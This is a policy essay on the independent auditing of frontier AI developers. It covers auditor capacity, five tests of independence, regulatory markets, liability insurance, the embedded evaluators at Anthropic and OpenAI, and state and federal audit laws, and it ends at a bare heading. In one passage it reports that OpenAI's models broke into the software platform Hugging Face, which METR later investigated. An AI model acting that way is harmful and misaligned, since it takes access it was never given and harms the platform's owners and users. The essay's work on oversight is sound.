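Suppose the law requires the base case, but the office has only 18 people. That gives it 216 person-months a year for 12 assessments, or 18 person-months per assessment, when each one takes 40. The staff could refuse some of the work or miss deadlines, but they would more likely drop the interviews, stop repeating the company's tests and rely on its documents. The office would still publish 12 reports labelled level 2, but the work in them would be closer to level 1.

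Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, asked why so much foreign aid had done so little to help weak states perform basic tasks. They blamed "premature load bearing", in which donors and governments expect too much of a system that is still developing. They also described "isomorphic mimicry", in which an institution copies the outward form of a successful one without doing its job. The two reinforce each other, because an overloaded agency can produce laws, job titles and reports more easily than results. They estimated that Haiti and Liberia would need many decades to reach even India's moderate level of administrative capability, far longer than an aid program can wait to show success.

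A case from Rajasthan, which Pritchett has used in related work, shows how a check can stop working. A nongovernmental organization recorded whether government nurses came to work, and the district administration agreed to punish the worst absentees. Attendance improved greatly at first. Officials then let nurses claim more and more "exempt" days, and Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) found that the scheme had become completely ineffective after 18 months. More monitors would not have fixed this, because the problem was the administration's unwillingness to act on the records, which a planner who looks only at headcount would miss.

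Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in AI auditing. Demand for audits can help the market grow, but asking auditors for the impossible encourages them to cut corners. They recommend that funders publish regular estimates of how many audits the field can perform at a given quality. A legislature could then expand the duty as capacity grew. If two of the six developers received level 2 assessments (40 person-months each) and the other four received level 1 assessments (six person-months each), all twice a year, the work would need about 17 staff, which the 18-person office could provide.

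### Whether a weak auditor is worse than none

Even a modest program faces the objection that it could give false assurance. Customers, insurers and officials may take fewer precautions once an auditor has approved a model. If the audit catches little, dropping those precautions can add more risk than the audit removes.

In an invented example with 100 dangerous models and no audit, other people's precautions catch 50 of the models before they do harm. A weak audit catches 20, but everyone else relaxes and catches only 30 percent of the remaining 80, or 24, so 56 get through instead of 50. If the audit caught 40 and everyone else still caught 30 percent of the rest, 42 would get through. With these numbers, the audit has to catch about 29 to avoid making matters worse.

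Nobody has measured those quantities for frontier AI, but there are grounds for concern. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little beyond the settings tested. In the same report, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that testing several interacting agents instead of a single model adds many sources of variation. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing has a long-standing "expectations gap", because the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud and auditors promise much less. The harm would be greater if the law rewarded a clean report. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

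Defenders of small auditors reply that institutions learn by starting with limited work, as the IAEA and Britain's institute did. Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to build expertise by carrying out audits themselves. METR had only two employees and a contractor on the team that examined how OpenAI's models broke into the software platform Hugging Face. The investigation produced public evidence that would otherwise have come only from OpenAI.

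This reply is stronger when an audit finds a danger than when it finds none. If a small team shows that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, the finding holds however few people were involved. If the team finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely the team was to find a real danger. Suppose 10 percent of models are dangerous and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 20 percent of dangerous models, a clean report lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 8 percent. If it catches 80 percent, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2 percent.

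A new auditor can do useful work before it can certify that a developer is safe. Its reports should state what it examined, what the company withheld and which changes would make the findings out of date. Governments and insurers should treat an early clean report as weak evidence and keep their other precautions. If a plan relies on the auditor's reports to justify releasing dangerous models, the auditor must have the capacity for deeper assessments before it takes on that role.

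## Whether the actor would be independent of those it checks

An auditor with enough staff and full access may still keep quiet about what it finds. A checker is independent of a company if the company cannot reward it for a favorable report, punish it for a critical one, or keep its findings from the people who need them. Training and experience improve a checker's ability to find problems, but its independence depends mostly on the terms on which it works.

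Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements. The EU AI Office's workshop report, presented in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, also treats them as separate subjects. The public learns of a danger only if the evaluator finds and reports it. For example, an evaluator that finds 90 percent of dangers but reports only 40 percent of those would expose 36 percent of all dangers, while a less skilled one that finds 50 percent and reports 90 percent of those would expose 45 percent.

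### Five questions about independence

Planners can test a proposed checker's independence by asking who holds five powers over it:

1. Who selects the checker? A company that makes the choice can look for a lenient one.
2. Who pays it? A checker that needs a client's fees has a reason to keep that client happy.
3. Who controls access? A company that decides which models, records and staff the checker sees can steer it away from a problem.
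4. Who may block publication? A finding that only the company reads puts little pressure on it.
5. Who can dismiss it? A company that can end the arrangement, or decline to renew it, can punish a critical report.

A developer that chooses which assessment to publish can distort results even if every checker is honest. Suppose a developer privately consults three assessors, each of whom has an independent 30 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one of them produces a clean report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If the developer may publish whichever report it likes, the public is more than twice as likely to see a clean report on a flawed model as it would be with a single assessor. Requiring developers to register each assessment before it starts, and to disclose all the results, would remove this advantage.

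Financial auditing shows what can happen when a company chooses and pays whoever checks it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. If Andersen had objected to Enron's accounts, it would have risked losing the consulting work as well as the audit. After both companies collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the fee.

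Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch to a more generous agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices also contributed, so the figure does not measure the effect of the conflict alone, and it would take an experiment to separate that effect from honest error.

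### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own private auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

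The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Under the old system, plants often paid less than that.
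- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed more closely with the back-checks earned more.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that they made up numbers that would pass.

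Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems during the experiment, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new system. This is the best evidence that competence was not the main problem, since the same people could take accurate readings when they had a reason to.

The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of plants under the old system, because the honest reports went to a regulator who read them and had the legal power to punish polluters. The average fall was modest and came mainly from the plants with the highest readings, which the regulator was also most likely to punish severely.

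The plants under the new system got all of its parts at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, because an auditor assigned to a plant at random can still save effort by inventing numbers. A plan that copies only one part can't be expected to have the full effect.

Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against a legal limit, and a second team could repeat their readings, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed limit for many risks and much of their work is judgment. A second team could still rerun a sample of the AI tests and see whether it reached the same conclusion. The number of checkers also differs. If only three organizations are qualified to evaluate AI, random assignment gives each developer a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient one, which is still much better than letting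 the developer choose.

### Regulatory markets

Random assignment takes away the company's choice. A better-known proposal for AI keeps that choice but limits it to checkers that the government has approved. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls this arrangement a regulatory market, and she wants it to draw private investment and innovation into regulation. It works in four steps:

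1. The government sets the outcomes that AI developers must achieve, such as a maximum rate of some harm, but leaves the methods open.
2. Private companies apply for licenses to act as regulators, and have to show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government monitors the private regulators and can withdraw a license from one whose clients fall short.

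Private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems. Supporters argue that legislators understand these systems less well than the laboratories do, and that fixed rules would quickly become outdated as the technology changes. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Recent bills call the private checkers independent verification organizations (IVOs).

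*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes how far the idea of independent verification organizations (IVOs) has spread. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five. An IVO's certificate would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

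The essay's main objection is that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. Licensing changes which organizations are eligible, but leaves selection and payment much as they were for Andersen and the rating agencies. A developer can also in effect dismiss an IVO by moving its business to another.

The government's power to withdraw licenses discourages leniency, but whether it does so enough depends on how often officials detect leniency. Suppose that going easy on a developer earns an IVO an extra $2 million a year, while losing its license would cost it $20 million. An IVO that cares only about money would profit from leniency unless officials have at least a 10 percent chance each year of catching it and withdrawing the license.

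For common harms, officials could reach that level by comparing outcomes. If one IVO's clients had twice as many data leaks as another's, officials would know which IVO to investigate. Catastrophes are too rare for this. A lax IVO and a strict one could both go ten years without a disaster among their clients, and the government would learn of the difference only after a disaster happened. Officials would need a public team to repeat part of each IVO's work, much like Gujarat's back-checks. That team would need scarce experts of its own, so a plan for licensed verifiers may depend on a second assumed actor.

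Hadfield also proposes a registry that could supply some of the information. Developers would tell the government confidentially how large their most advanced models are, what data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know about. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, and the government could halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Officials could compare an IVO's report with the developer's disclosures. But the disclosures also come from the developer, so they would not reveal a problem that it had hidden from both the IVO and the government.

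### Making insurers do the checking

AI Frontiers proposes replacing a checker hired by the developer with compulsory liability insurance for harm the developer's systems cause. Before selling a policy, the insurer would assess the developer's safety, then set a premium, demand changes or refuse cover. An insurer that was too lenient would later have to pay the claims out of its own capital.

The developer would still select and pay its insurer, as it would with an IVO. An IVO that misses a danger may lose its reputation or its license, but an insurer would also lose money in proportion to the claims. Insurers could hire evaluators themselves, and those evaluators would have a client who wants to hear about problems.

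The alternative relies on insurers able and willing to price the risk. Insurers already exist, with capital, lawyers and public supervisors, but they set prices largely from past claims, and there are none for catastrophic AI accidents. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The insurer's expected annual cost is between $100,000 and $10 million. With a range that wide, it can't reliably charge a careless developer more than a careful one.

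Policy limits also weaken the incentive. If a policy is capped at $1 billion and a catastrophe does $100 billion of damage, the insurer carries only 1 percent of the loss and has little financial reason to worry about the rest. A small insurer might collect premiums for years and then go bankrupt when the disaster came. Raising the limit would help, but fewer insurers could then afford to offer a policy. Insurance also covers only harm for which a court would hold the developer liable.

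In the 1950s, American insurers together offered only about $60 million of cover for each nuclear plant, far less than a serious accident might cost. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added up to $500 million in government indemnity and capped the industry's liability at the combined amount. Insurers had their own money at stake and so had a reason to inspect the plants, but the public carried the risk of the worst accidents. Compulsory AI insurance would probably need a similar backstop, and a plan should specify who would provide it.

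Insurance is more promising for harms that are frequent enough to price, such as data leaks or faulty advice from a product. For catastrophic risk, a plan that replaces auditors with insurers still has to assume that someone able to judge a frontier developer will exist. The insurers would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors.

### METR at Anthropic

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to test another arrangement, the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic published its terms with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16.

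According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (a model's internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

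Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

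METR also does well on financial independence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and is funded by donations and public grants. By contrast, Anthropic and Accenture, another of its evaluators, have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a valuable relationship to protect.

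METR's independence is weakest on selection and dismissal, because Anthropic chose METR and no law requires Anthropic to keep it in the role. A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. He also cited METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research center it works from also hosts some of those employees. He argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

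Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The comparison fails on the fifth question, because the law gives bank examiners the right to be there, and a bank that dislikes their report cannot remove them.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to its host. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's risk report, on how far AI could speed up AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey the section relied on. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the criticism did not end the relationship. But METR criticized an argument and did not call for Anthropic to halt a release. Such a call would give Anthropic a much stronger incentive to end the arrangement.

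### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety risks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to OpenAI, assessors can use some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

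UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access under its terms with OpenAI is restricted to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

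According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

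| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR's donors for its part; Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Who controls access? | Anthropic, but access is close to that of its risk staff | OpenAI, separately for each assessor; Apollo sees agreed models and approved staff |
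| Who may block publication? | Nobody; Anthropic can redact narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and decline to confirm what Apollo hears from staff |
| Who can dismiss? | Probably Anthropic, since no law keeps METR there | Probably OpenAI, which can also decline to renew Apollo's four-month pilot |

Goodfire's role is the least independent of the four. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but helping a company improve its models is a different job from checking the company for the public.

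### The dispute over Altman's pledge

In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself called METR's assignment less expansive than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the terms described in the article largely match those that the assessors and OpenAI have published.

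OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors may also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. thezvi welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that commitment.

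The critics are right about access, because Apollo's team cannot read internal discussions and talk to any colleague, as an employee normally can. OpenAI and Anthropic differ less on publication than the criticism suggests, since neither may suppress a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Reuters reported, via CNA, that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. OpenAI's terms could improve in the same way.

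The dispute also involves three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

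Dismissed employees may have a grievance, and their complaint does not show that OpenAI fired them for helping evaluators. But Korbak had seen what outsiders need in such an investigation. The case also shows that the fifth question should cover the people inside a company who help a checker. A company with no power over its evaluator can still discourage candor if staff believe that talking to the evaluator will put their jobs at risk. On October 14, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. Such interviews, combined with legal protection against retaliation, would address much of the problem.

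### Pressure that contracts do not reach

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published its own independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard leaves large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. It lets donors to an evaluator hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

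Bak-Coleman calls current evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. The loopholes would let a biased evaluator comply with the standard, but they don't prove that any evaluator has changed a finding. Several are also easy to close. An evaluator could require staff to report job offers, bar them from joining a company for a year after assessing it, and publish its large donors' holdings in AI companies.

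An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to remove, because it exists wherever the company chooses its evaluators. METR takes no company money but still has this incentive, since an evaluator whose purpose is to study frontier models needs access to them as much as a commercial auditor needs fees. An outside body would have to choose the evaluators instead, either by assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, or through officials, as one California proposal would do. That body could also give each evaluator a fixed term that the company cannot cut short or refuse to renew. If developers paid into a common fund, the same body could pay the evaluators from it.

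These changes would give the selecting body a lot of power, so planners should ask the five questions about it as well. An industry association funded by the developers would recreate the original conflict of interest indirectly. A government agency would be more independent of the companies, but ministers or legislators could cut its budget or replace its head if its evaluators embarrassed a company they favored. Fixed terms for its leaders and a legal duty to publish evaluators' reports would make that harder.

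## Whether a legal requirement brings the missing actor into existence

Most of the changes that would make AI evaluators more independent need a law behind them, because no company has to accept an assessor that somebody else picked. Some supporters of such laws expect them to cure the shortage of assessors as well. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A legal duty to undergo an audit creates customers who must pay for one.
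2. Their money attracts people who are qualified to do the work.
3. These people are ready before the duty takes effect.
4. A legislature can therefore pass the duty without waiting for auditors to exist.

Fathom (2026), the nonprofit behind the model legislation for private verifiers, welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act as a bill to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Demand often creates supply, but each premise can fail for its own reasons, in ways that older laws illustrate.

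### Whether a duty creates paying customers

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 5, 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit centers on impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.6.

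For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The 373 that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it, which is what the paper's title refers to.

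The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the agency struggled most when employers disclosed nothing, so employers that ignored the law completely were the hardest to catch.

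Auditors were available. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their auditing firm, Eticas, collected audits made under the law and built software to help employers comply. But auditors lacked customers, because few employers had a financial reason to buy an audit. If an agency catches one violator in 17, an employer that cares only about money will pay for an audit only if the fine is more than 17 times the audit's price.

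A duty on frontier developers would be much easier to enforce, because there are only a handful of them and a missing report would be obvious. But the size of the fine still matters. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits of these companies, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately deep audit at $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit could cost a developer no more than buying it. An open refusal would also damage the developer's reputation and invite a lawsuit, so the law will probably create customers for auditors, though some may want the cheapest audit that complies.

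### Whether the money attracts qualified people

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, seems to support the argument. President Bush signed it on July 30, 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had 270 days to determine that the board could do its job, and did so in April 2003. Accounting firms then had 180 days to register, and nearly 600 met the October deadline. The new system was therefore in place about 15 months after Bush signed the law.

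But Congress created the PCAOB to supervise a profession that already existed. Federal law had required outside audits of public companies since the 1930s, and the United States had accounting degrees, a licensing examination and agreed accounting standards. AI auditing has no equivalent of these. The PCAOB is a good precedent for how quickly Congress can set up a body to license AI auditors, but not for how quickly the auditors will appear.

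Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, give earlier examples. Underwriters Laboratories opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, which were causing building fires. Some decades earlier, the city's Board of Trade had introduced standard grades for grain so that buyers did not have to inspect every wagon. They also credit the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with building a profession around company audits. The securities example is weaker than it looks, because New York had licensed accountants since 1896 and most large listed companies hired outside auditors before 1933.

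In the other two examples, the demand came largely from people who wanted accurate answers. Insurers lost money when a faulty product caused a fire, and grain buyers lost money on a bad load. A developer that buys an audit because the law requires it has no such reason to prefer a strict auditor. The plants in Gujarat were also legally required to buy audits, and they were able to hire auditors who invented passing results.

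An audit mandate attracts whoever the law accepts as an auditor, so its effect depends heavily on how strictly the law defines one. New York City set few conditions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Such loose rules let auditors start work immediately, but two audits of the same tool may not be comparable.

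More money also can't immediately produce knowledge that nobody has. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Paying customers would fund more research into better methods, but a law can't determine when that research will succeed.

### Whether they arrive in time

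The European Union adopted a stricter definition for medical devices in April 2017. Its Medical Device Regulation requires most devices that carry more than minimal risk to have a certificate from a "notified body". These are mostly private organizations that national authorities inspect and approve. Organizations that had certified devices under the old rules had to apply again. The first approval came in January 2019, about 20 months after the regulation entered into force, and the new rules were due to apply from May 2020.

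The EU postponed that date by a year because of the pandemic, but certificates issued under the old rules would still expire by May 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had sent in 8,120 applications, and the 36 approved bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, about a quarter of those requested. Hospitals and manufacturers warned that useful devices would disappear from the market. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

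Demand for certification was ample, since a manufacturer without a certificate would eventually lose the right to sell its product. But a firm that wanted to become a notified body could not speed up its approval by charging higher fees, because only a government could approve it. Many manufacturers also applied late or sent incomplete files, so the shortage of certifiers doesn't explain the whole delay. By 2025 there were around 50 approved bodies, so demand had brought in suppliers, but years later than the regulation's schedule allowed for.

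The EU's AI Act had a similar problem. Its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to begin in August 2026. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the first group until December 2027 and the second until August 2028.

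When the European Commission proposed the delay, it cited the late designation of national authorities and assessment bodies, as well as a lack of technical standards and guidance. Hanane Taidi, who heads the trade association for assessment companies, told Euronews (2025) that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. She said no assessment body could receive official approval until they did, which left companies that were willing to do the work waiting.

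Missing standards were probably a larger reason for the delay than a shortage of assessors. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit, assess their own compliance. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to products that already needed it under other laws. A shortage of assessors would therefore have affected a minority of companies, while nearly all of them needed the standards to know what compliance meant. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar account. European companies had also lobbied for a pause, so a lack of preparation may have given legislators a reason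 for a delay that some of them already wanted.

Both European cases show that an audit market can need several public actors to write the standard and approve the assessors before private actors can begin. The market cannot do these jobs itself, at least when the law reserves them for officials.

### What American law now requires

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, compares the three main state laws on frontier AI and finds that only Illinois requires independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, regulates the same companies, but neither it nor California's equivalent law on safety frameworks creates demand for auditors. California has separately passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with auditors' standards and registration. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing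 system, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. During the debate, lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditors' qualifications, the Daily Herald reported. Auditors have almost 18 months from the signing to prepare.

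The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The Act creates no license, register or disciplinary body for auditors. The state may charge developers for the cost of administering the law, but the Act provides no money to train auditors. Its audit and penalty clauses make no exception for a year in which too few auditors are available.

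Malackowski and Malackowski conclude that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". They run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if the state created such a profession. They argue that accounting firms have not yet built frontier AI expertise into their methods, and that specialist laboratories often have research ties to the developers. They also say the Act forbids such ties, but its text forbids a financial interest, which is narrower. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, might well qualify. An accounting firm could also meet the competence test by hiring evaluators as contractors.

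Illinois is therefore unlikely to lack auditors entirely in January 2028. A more likely problem is that the first audits will be shallow, because the Act sets no minimum depth and the best evaluators have little time to spare. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

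At the federal level, the White House Accord has already created some demand for assessors. Within seven weeks of the signing, OpenAI announced agreements with four of them and presented these as fulfilling the Accord. All four organizations already existed. A voluntary promise can therefore produce quick results by using the few existing evaluators, but this is weak evidence that it will lead to new ones.

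The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go much further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it still in committee in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's outside assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill. The bill contains two duties, one of which closely resembles the Illinois audit.

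| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: ongoing verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Question for the checker | Did the developer meet its duties under the Act, including following its own safety framework? | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
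| Who may check | A competent third party with no financial interest | A competent third party with no financial interest | A federally licensed verifier (IVO) |
| Start | January 1, 2028 | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the government licenses the first IVO with capacity for a client |

All three cover only developers whose models used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. New developers that qualify later get 90 days.

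The bill's drafters evidently noticed that licensed verifiers do not exist yet, because they tied the start of verification to the first license. But they gave less thought to the office that would issue it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, among several other tasks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this position. An earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and special powers to hire technical experts at higher pay. The bill as introduced has neither, and the fees the office may charge cover only the cost of registering developers.

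The sponsors could add money and hiring powers as the bill moves through Congress. As written, though, the bill may never force anyone to fix a shortage of verifiers. If the office lacks the staff to license anyone, the verification duty never begins, so no developer breaks the law by going unverified. The yearly audit would start regardless, but auditors would need no license and would get no public money.

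The bill could also weaken existing demand. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and its sponsors had laws such as SB 315 in mind. A firm that trains staff for Illinois audits can't be sure those audits will still be required in 2028. This risk is reduced because the federal audit uses almost the same test of competence, so the same staff could do both.

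### Writing a duty that allows for missing auditors

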